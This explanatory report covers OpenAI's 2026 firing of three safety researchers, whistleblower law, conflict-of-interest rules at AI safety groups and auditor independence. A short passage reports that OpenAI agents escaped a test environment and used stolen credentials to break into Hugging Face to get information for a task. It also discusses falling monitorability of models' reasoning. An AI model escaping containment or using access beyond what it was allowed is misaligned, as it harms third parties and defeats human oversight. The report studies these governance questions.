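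Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company then dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

Staff still had to keep the company's secrets. Without a non-disparagement agreement, a former employee can call OpenAI reckless, but a duty of confidentiality may prevent them from showing why. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter about this problem. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for offering few details. That description was fair, but the signatories were objecting to confidentiality duties that can prevent people from giving such details.

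OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators asked how those channels worked. They noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, and asked whether OpenAI followed the same rule.

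### What the three researchers were working on

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. They were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A congressional letter published by Representative Casar's office suggests the break-in happened several days before OpenAI noticed.

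OpenAI let METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Both studied monitorability, meaning how well people can detect a model's misbehaviour, for instance by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Korbak had helped find out why monitorability had fallen in OpenAI's newest models, the Astra class. Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to agree not to let it fall further.

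Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. The July open letter, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, was named after this term.

All three knew people at other organisations that study AI safety. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Korbak had worked at Anthropic. Talking to outsiders was part of Korbak's and Balesni's jobs, so the dispute is about what they shared and whether they had permission.

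### The dispute in October 2026

The researchers set out their case in a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight groups, including the Safety and Security Committee, and published it on October 8 (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). The main reports on the exchange are NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

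| Date in 2026 | Event | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| September 1 | The Information publishes an article about Astra and monitorability | Both sides; the researchers deny being its source |
| September 12 | Altman promises to give outside evaluators more access | Both sides |
| By October 1 | OpenAI dismisses the three researchers | Both sides |
| October 1 | OpenAI says its investigation found that they mishandled sensitive information | The finding rests on OpenAI alone |
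| October 7 | A research leader tells staff that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns | The memo comes from OpenAI; the researchers dispute the claim |
| October 8 | The researchers publish their letter and describe the reasons they were given | The reasons rest on the researchers alone |
| October 9 | OpenAI stands by the dismissals but says it agrees with the letter's recommendations | Both sides accept the recommendations |

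OpenAI has explained the dismissals only in general terms. On October 1 it said the three had acted "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The next day, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports that some of the material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. In its public statement a week later, OpenAI described "a significant breach of trust" that went further than the researchers had disclosed (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026)), but it did not say what the breach was.

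The researchers each described a different reason:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR. He heard this only verbally, and nobody told him which messages were at fault. A security guard then walked him out of the building.
- **Balesni** says that in his exit call the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies ever sharing any. According to the letter, he took out sensitive details before sending documents, kept his managers informed and believed that senior people supported his work.
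- **Wang** says OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, and says the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages then appeared mixed in with her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI has partly supported Korbak's account of what he was told. It did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini, but it told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. If NPR's paraphrase is accurate, OpenAI thinks some of the mishandling happened during that work.

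The researchers' account does not rule out a breach of policy. They wrote that they do not believe they went outside their jobs, and that Korbak "made every effort" to follow the policies as they stood at the time. They also wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way. Someone can act in good faith under those conditions and still send a file that a rule forbids.

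The researchers also denied an allegation that OpenAI has not made in public. According to rumours inside the company, somebody had shared a "board-level memo". The researchers say nobody at OpenAI raised this with them, so they had no chance to correct what they think is a mistake.

### Why outsiders cannot easily tell

An accusation about secrets is hard to argue in public. OpenAI cannot describe exactly what was shared without revealing more of it, and Korbak cannot publish his messages to METR to show they were harmless without risking a real breach. But OpenAI could have said, without helping a competitor, roughly how many documents were involved, whether they went to anyone besides METR and whether the sender had asked for permission.

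The kind of work the researchers did is also poor evidence for either side. People who investigate an embarrassing incident with outsiders such as METR have more chances than other colleagues to break a rule about information, and more chances to irritate their managers. Even if OpenAI punished only genuine breaches, it would still dismiss safety researchers who work with outsiders more often than most other staff.

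A company can also have mixed motives. It may search a critic's messages more thoroughly than anyone else's and find something that really does break the rules. The best question is therefore whether OpenAI would have dismissed an employee who did the same things but had never caused it trouble. Four kinds of evidence would help answer that question.

| Evidence | Would suggest discipline | Would suggest retaliation |
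|---|---|---|
| Written rules | A dated policy clearly banned the conduct | The rule was vague, or OpenAI wrote it afterwards |
| Comparable cases | Staff who had not criticised OpenAI lost their jobs for similar breaches | Such staff received a warning or nothing |
| Timing | The inquiry began with a specific breach | The inquiry began with a complaint or an embarrassing report |
| Independent review | An outsider who heard both sides confirms the reasons | An outsider finds that the records contradict the reasons |

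### The rules and the comparable cases

OpenAI says the researchers broke "clear policies". The researchers say people at the company now have to guess what is allowed, and they asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations. If the policies are as clear as OpenAI says, it could publish the relevant passages and say when they took effect. The dates matter most for Korbak, who was working with METR while the rules for that work were still changing.

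Comparable cases would be even more informative. If OpenAI found that 30 employees had sent material to outsiders without approval, but dismissed three well-known critics and only warned the other 27, the breach alone would not explain who lost their job. If it dismissed all 30, the three critics would have little reason to complain. OpenAI has published nothing that allows this comparison.

The closest known case is Aschenbrenner's. By his own account, OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 after he sent a redacted document to outside researchers. This weakens the 2026 researchers' argument that such sharing was normal, because OpenAI staff had reason to know that it could get them dismissed. But Aschenbrenner was a critic too, so his case doesn't show how OpenAI treats staff who haven't criticised it.

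Early in 2026 OpenAI also dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. The company accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Wang may have had cases like these in mind when she wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances.

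The three dismissals may look like a pattern because journalists choose which dismissals to report. The press covers the dismissal of a well-known critic but not that of a salesperson who forwards a confidential spreadsheet. Criticism alone also cannot explain whom OpenAI dismissed, since 394 of its employees had signed the July letter.

### The timing of the inquiry

OpenAI dismissed the researchers about five weeks after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack, and less than three weeks after Altman promised evaluators more access. The timing could support a suspicion of retaliation, but The Information's article on Astra had also appeared in between, on September 1, and most companies would look for the source of such an article. People who worked on monitorability would have been obvious suspects, even if they had nothing to do with it.

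The researchers' denial that they were the source is plausible. They say the article undermined their attempt to get several companies to agree on limits, and such negotiations tend to go better in private. Even if they were not the source, a search for the leaker could have turned up other messages that OpenAI objected to. The company also had an unusual reason to worry about secrecy that week, because staff had found the hidden recorder in its conference room on September 30. Nobody has connected the recorder to the three researchers.

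OpenAI has not said when its inquiry began or what prompted it, though it could do so without disclosing anything sensitive. If the inquiry began before September 1, the search for The Information's source could not have prompted it.

### An independent review

OpenAI called its inquiry "a thorough investigation" (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026)), but it was internal and, by the researchers' account, not very fair. Korbak says he received nothing in writing, and all three say they never heard the allegation about the memo. Companies sometimes remove suspected leakers abruptly to stop them from taking more. That can justify cutting off someone's access the same day, but not withholding the specific accusation a week later.

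Wang's case would be the easiest to check. OpenAI should have her requests to the IT department, a log of the messages opened in the executive's inbox and her report to the executive. If the records show that she opened one message by accident and reported it promptly, dismissal looks very harsh. Her account is not credible if they show that she opened messages over several weeks. An outside lawyer could probably find out within a few days which of these happened.

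Korbak's case would take longer, because a reviewer would have to compare his messages with rules that were changing at the time. METR could help, since it presumably has copies of what he sent, but it declined to comment to NPR. It is also not neutral, because Korbak was its main technical contact and it needs OpenAI's permission to continue its work there.

The Safety and Security Committee could order a review. Three weeks before the dismissals, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had sent OpenAI questions about its agents' attacks, including when the committee had learned of them, what part it had played in the work with independent auditors, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. Because the committee is made up of board members, it would still be reviewing its own company's decision, so it would need to let an outsider examine the evidence and speak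 publicly about it.

OpenAI could do this without publishing the evidence. Effective Ventures kept its FTX report private, but the lead investigator publicly confirmed its summary. A similar statement about the researchers could confirm whether a written rule existed, whether each of them broke it and whether OpenAI had treated other people the same way.

Until then, neither explanation deserves much confidence. Balesni's claim that the dismissals were "pretextual" and OpenAI's claim that they had nothing to do with speaking out both go further than the evidence each has given. OpenAI has more to explain, because it made the accusation and holds nearly all the records. Its flat denial is also risky, because it would add to the damage if it turned out to be false.

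### The effect on other staff

The researchers say OpenAI's public and internal statements about them have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang told those colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". These are the impressions of people who had just lost their jobs, but Forlini also reported continued controversy among OpenAI's staff.

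Kokotajlo made a similar complaint two years earlier. He told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research on AI's risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Fear of speaking is hard to measure, because a researcher who decides not to send a worrying result to METR leaves no record of the decision. Later signs may include fewer papers written with outsiders or slower answers to evaluators. This fear doesn't depend on whether the dismissals were justified. If staff don't know which rule the three broke, they will avoid anything that resembles what the three did, including work that OpenAI wants them to do.

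That would be a problem for the company too, because it says it wants outside evaluators. In the October 7 memo, the research leader wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations. They had asked it to do three things:

- Give outside auditors the continuing access that Altman had promised, including in its work with METR.
- Avoid developments that would make its most advanced models harder to monitor.
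- Let its safety researchers speak openly with colleagues and outside experts, under clear rules.

OpenAI said on October 9 that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. A generous contract with METR would address Balesni's fear that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut METR off. It would do less to rebut the charge that OpenAI had punished particular people, since a company can welcome an auditor and still dismiss the employees who helped that auditor most.

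Employees who disagree with OpenAI can also resign. Their reasons are usually easier to establish because they choose when to leave and can explain themselves. One researcher quit early in 2026 because she had "deep reservations" about advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could be used to manipulate people. But someone who resigns gives up their influence inside the company, and the three researchers had wanted to stay.

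### Congress, and a comparison with Anthropic

On October 31, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Their letter could embarrass the company, but only a subpoena or court order could force Altman to hand over the policies or the investigators' findings.

Anthropic's response to Coxon in September seems to contrast with OpenAI's dismissals. Evan Hubinger and Dario Amodei largely agreed with him publicly, so other employees could reasonably conclude that this kind of criticism was safe.

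But Hubinger had expressed an opinion, and OpenAI also says its staff are free to do that. OpenAI's dispute with Korbak and Balesni is about information that reached outsiders. Anthropic has also been strict about information, as its redactions to METR's November report show. Anthropic's tolerance would face a comparable test if one of its researchers, acting in good faith, showed METR something the company wanted to keep private.

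## The rules organisations have written down

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" and improper access to systems as misconduct. OpenAI published it almost nine months before dismissing its three safety researchers, who say the company accused them of similar misconduct. But the policy does not explain who can authorise a researcher to send a document to an evaluator such as METR, which was the point in dispute with Korbak and Balesni.

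Two other organisations publish enough to compare in detail. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* is an undated public summary of an internal document. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) is a blog post that shares some details of another internal document.

| | Coefficient Giving | Apollo Research | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
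| Shares and relationships | Grant staff list them and update the list at least yearly | Anyone with a financial interest leaves the evaluation | Self-dealing and undisclosed relationships are misconduct |
| Gifts and payments | Decline gifts if possible; disclose any above $50 | No extra grants or investments from organisations it evaluates | Bribery is misconduct |
| Who enforces the rules | Legal team | Nobody named | Compliance, Employee Relations, Legal or Security |
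| After a breach | Failure to disclose may count as a performance issue | Not stated | Discipline; for retaliation, up to dismissal |

### Shares and relationships

At Coefficient, everyone who investigates grants keeps a list of the relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and investments that might overlap with their work. The legal team reads the list and recommends how to handle each conflict. It can recommend having the person tell the others who approve the grant about the conflict, bringing in an independent reviewer, or taking the person off the investigation.

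Coefficient promises never to hold disclosing too much against anyone. This is sensible because people judge their own conflicts of interest badly and would otherwise keep quiet about the doubtful ones.

Transformer, an AI news outlet, sets narrower rules for its reporters in *Editorial standards and ethics*. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly, and the outlet discloses the tie when the reporter writes about the company's competitors. The outlet does not disclose friendships, but it forbids staff to own individual stocks in companies it covers.

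Coefficient and Transformer treat friendships differently partly because Coefficient's staff disclose friendships to a lawyer, whereas Transformer's disclosures go to every reader. People will admit more in private, but this privacy means a rejected applicant to Coefficient cannot find out whether their assessor was a close friend of a rival.

The rule in Apollo's post covers only financial interests and does not mention friends, partners or former employers, though the internal policy may. Unlike METR, which takes no money from AI companies, Apollo generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a market rate, but refuses any fee that depends on the result. It argues that evaluators deserve fair pay until the field has found a better way to fund them. That may be true, but a company that pays a fixed fee can still decline to hire the same evaluator again.

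Other organisations publish less. Epoch AI lists its clients, who have included xAI and Anthropic, but appears to have published no conflict policy for staff. An older blog post, *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public*, found a similar gap at organisations linked to effective altruism. Rethink Priorities and the Effective Altruism Foundation would supply their policies on request but had not put them online, and the post found none for Charity Entrepreneurship or Founders Pledge. Rethink Priorities then shared its policy in reply to the post, so it had no strong reason to hide it.

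### A researcher with shares in the company

Suppose a researcher owns $200,000 of shares in an AI company and her employer asks her to lead an evaluation of it. If a damaging report cut the company's value by 5%, she would lose $10,000.

Apollo recuses "any individual who is considered to have a financial interest" from the evaluation concerned. A lead evaluator with a stake of any size in the company being evaluated therefore takes no part, and a colleague leads instead. The published rule does not settle whether unvested options or her husband's shares count as a financial interest, or whether she can return if she sells, so someone at Apollo still has to decide.

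Coefficient gives out grants and does not test models, but its legal team rules on conflicts of every kind, so it would handle a request like this one. Her case would go through these steps:

1. If she investigates grants, her shares should already be on her disclosure list.
2. When the request arrives, she tells her manager and anyone else who must approve the work.
3. The legal team considers how serious the conflict is, how biased she might be or appear, and whether somebody else could reasonably do the job.
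4. It recommends disclosure, an independent reviewer or recusal.

With $200,000 at stake, the lawyers would probably recommend that she recuse herself. But if she were the only person who understood the company's systems, they could let her continue and have someone else check her work.

Apollo's rule is better suited to the person who leads an evaluation, because outsiders can predict how it will apply and nobody has to trust a private judgement about how biased she is. The drawback is that the team cannot even ask her a technical question. A good compromise would let her answer factual questions but bar her from choosing the tests or wording the findings.

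Selling the shares may not solve the problem. Coefficient forbids staff to trade in companies on its restricted list, so if this company is on the list, she would need an exception to sell. Shares in a private company can also be hard to sell quickly. And once she has seen confidential test results, selling could amount to insider trading. An employer should therefore ask about shares before it shows a researcher anything confidential.

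### Gifts and outside payments

Coefficient tells staff to refuse gifts from grantees, applicants and contractors if they can do so politely, and otherwise to share gifts such as fruit baskets with colleagues. Staff need approval before accepting a fee or wages from anyone outside the organisation, even at market rates, and must tell the legal team about offers of free travel or conference tickets. Transformer also sets its gift limit at around $50. Its reporters may keep a tote bag but not a laptop, and the outlet pays for them to go to corporate events.

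These rules are easy to follow and stop small favours from building up, but they do little about the larger benefits that organisations receive. An evaluator could refuse every small gift and still accept free use of a company's models, as METR does. Apollo's ban on "miscellaneous grants or investments" from organisations it evaluates comes closer to addressing the main problem, since it covers money paid to the organisation.

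### Public statements and social media

Most of the controversies in this field have involved something a person wrote or said, yet the published rules barely cover personal speech. Apollo commits to truthful and accurate communication with government, industry and the public. Epoch AI does no lobbying and takes no position on AI policy, but accepts that its staff have "their own (diverse) opinions". Neither explains what would happen if someone found an employee's offensive old posts, or whether staff may criticise their employer on X.

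OpenAI's published rules mainly concern secrets. In its announcement of the January policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in reports that the law protects. According to an appendix to the policy, the law in the European Union may also protect someone who goes to the press, but only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public or a failure to act on an earlier report.

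Leaving personal speech out of the rules gives staff some freedom, but it also means that managers decide what is unacceptable when journalists are already asking about it. A short rule could forbid threats, harassment and leaks, and tell staff not to claim to speak for the organisation when they don't. It should not restrict political opinions, partly because California law protects employees' political activity.

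### Complaints and investigations

Under the January policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. It checks the investigators for conflicts of interest, gathers documents and interviews the people involved. It then updates the person who complained within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances. After some cases, including harassment and retaliation, it may contact that person again 30 to 45 days later to ask whether anyone has punished them for it.

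Deadlines like these are useful. But at the Centre for Effective Altruism, Fran waited nine months before making a formal complaint about a document her managers already had. A deadline would have helped her only if someone had recognised the document as evidence of harassment and started counting the days.

The policy is weaker on the rights of the accused. OpenAI promises a process that is fair to "complainants and subjects", but does not promise to tell the accused every allegation or to give reasons in writing. The researchers dismissed in October complained of both omissions. Investigators also agree the outcome with "the appropriate manager", which is a poor safeguard if the employee has annoyed that manager.

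OpenAI handles concerns about AI safety through a different process. The compliance team, advised by experts, checks whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. The team can refer the matter to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. If a researcher believes that well-informed executives have made a dangerous choice, the process may only confirm that the right people made it with enough information.

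Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy as too general about the protection it offered. The 2026 version defines retaliation broadly enough to include isolating someone or cutting their responsibilities. But it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a manager who was retaliating would probably describe their actions that way.

Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). It has since published one, and AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, has reviewed it. The policy protects people who report breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules for increasingly capable models. Anthropic writes those rules, so it can change what counts as a breach. Separate policies, which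 Anthropic had not published, cover other misconduct.

AIWI's assessment of OpenAI's new policy named xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as competitors that had not published one. AIWI also advises employees to see their own lawyer before they escalate a serious concern, since the people who handle complaints work for the company. This is good advice even at a company with an excellent policy, because the company can change the policy and employees may not be able to enforce it.

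### Whistleblower law

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, gives some staff at AI companies rights they can enforce in court. It applies to developers that train the largest models, and protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

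The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send the employee monthly updates and brief their directors at least quarterly. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Nobody outside OpenAI can answer the similar question of whether it would have made the October dismissals anyway.

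SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures, so a researcher who sends METR a worrying file without permission would get no protection under the law. Sending the same file to the attorney general might be protected. The law also leaves out staff at METR, Epoch and other nonprofits, which do not train the models it covers. They have to rely on an older California law that protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government or a manager.

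Federal law forbids companies to retaliate against employees who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, discrimination and unsafe workplaces. Drew, in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, describes the rule as covering wrongdoing in general, but a dangerous AI model may break no federal law. A separate federal statute lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law.

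Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend protection to people who report security vulnerabilities and other dangers in AI systems. According to Inhumain's *AI Whistleblower Protection*, at least three such bills were before Congress in February 2026, and none had passed. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a proposal for such a law, would also protect staff who tell the government that a company has broken its public commitments. This would fill a gap, because much of AI safety still depends on companies' voluntary promises.

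AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know or understand their employers' whistleblowing policies.

### Trustees and boards

Charity law binds the people in charge of a nonprofit even if they have written no rules of their own. In England and Wales, trustees must act in the charity's best interests, manage its money responsibly and use reasonable care and skill. The Charity Commission expects them to identify conflicts of interest, deal with them and record how they did so. It also expects them to report any serious incident promptly, including one that threatens significant harm to the charity's reputation. Effective Ventures made such a report after FTX collapsed. The Commission can issue an official warning, open an inquiry, or suspend and remove trustees. A court can make trustees repay losses they caused by breaching their duties.

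In the United States, directors of a nonprofit owe it duties of care and loyalty under state law, which state attorneys general enforce. The Internal Revenue Service enforces federal limits on private gain from charities. If a charity overpays an insider, the insider owes a tax of 25% of the excess, and a further 200% if they don't correct it in time. In California, no more than 49% of a public benefit nonprofit's board may be people it pays or their close relatives.

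The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not require nonprofits to have a conflict-of-interest policy or a whistleblower policy, but larger charities must state on their annual Form 990 whether they have them, and how they monitor and enforce the conflict-of-interest policy. The completed forms are public, so a donor to the Center for AI Safety, for example, can look up its answers even without seeing the policies.

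These duties would not have decided most of the cases in this field. They are aimed at self-dealing and carelessness, and a fully loyal trustee can still choose the wrong donor. They also allow divided loyalties like those of Beckstead and MacAskill, provided the board manages them. Coefficient goes further and discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, because a board member's duties of loyalty and confidentiality could conflict with their job. It suggests that staff attend board meetings as observers or send detailed feedback instead.

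Apollo announced in January 2026 that it was leaving its charitable sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a public purpose but can have shareholders. Charity law's limits on private gain do not apply to such a company in the same way, so Apollo's own rules about who may invest in it now matter more.

### Auditors under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December the companies agreed dates for carrying it out, which Stan (2026) gives in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

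| Deadline | What Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

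The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors do not have to finish by any set date. The wording on boards is especially weak. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have its committee meet.

The accord also leaves each company to decide what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its safety controls, agree a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai's firm sells AI assurance, so she would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, but her description of the gap is accurate. Another auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living*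 (2026), arguing that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

The timetable makes it harder for companies to find an independent auditor. The White House announced the dates on December 3, which gave companies four weeks to hire one in a field with few qualified people. The easiest choice is a firm that already works for them. Anthropic has a head start because it already works with METR, Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio. It said in October that it was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

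Evaluators have tried to write a standard themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of such organisations, produced AEF-1, a document of about 19 pages on the minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, tests it against conflict rules in medicine and finds several holes:

- It asks whether staff work for the company *at the same time* as they evaluate it. That misses someone who left last month or is negotiating a job there. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks about the previous 48 months.
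- It bars control by the company under evaluation but does not expressly bar control by a competitor.
- It does not make evaluators disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies.

The first gap showed up in METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the correct answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR was more open than the standard required. But disclosure was too weak a remedy. A US financial auditor who starts discussing a job with a client has to report it and leave the audit.

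Bak-Coleman's example of competitor control is more speculative. OpenAI announced in November that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. Nobody has shown that Anthropic controls Goodfire or still owns the stake. If Anthropic does still own it, Goodfire should say so in its reports, because a harsh finding about OpenAI could help one of Goodfire's investors.

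Redactions can leave the public with little to check, even in an independent auditor's report. In November a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company could not give MPs the missing material, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The accord would be more useful if it required companies to show redacted evidence to a government institute.

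### Evidence on whether such rules work

The best evidence on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors paid this way were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

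Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a similar arrangement for AI, with companies paying into a common fund. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic also favours pooled or government funding. But the Tech Policy Press plan would start the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, the leading companies' own industry body. Judging by Gujarat, the companies should also give up the power to choose their auditors, and somebody should repeat part of the auditors' work.

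Disclosure has a weaker record. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guess was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. The advisers may have felt that the warning entitled them to exaggerate. An evaluator with a reputation to protect might behave better, but the result is a reason to remove a conflict of interest where possible.

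Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found in 2020 that US companies whose internal hotlines received more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines, so a busy hotline may mean that staff trust it. But Alexander Dyck and colleagues found in a 2010 study of fraud at large US companies that 82% of the employees named as whistleblowers lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

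AI safety organisations could add to this evidence by publishing how many times a year they recuse staff, uphold complaints or find retaliation. Coefficient, Apollo and OpenAI give no such figures in their published rules. Annual totals would show whether anybody uses the rules, though an organisation with 30 employees might have to combine several years to avoid identifying people.
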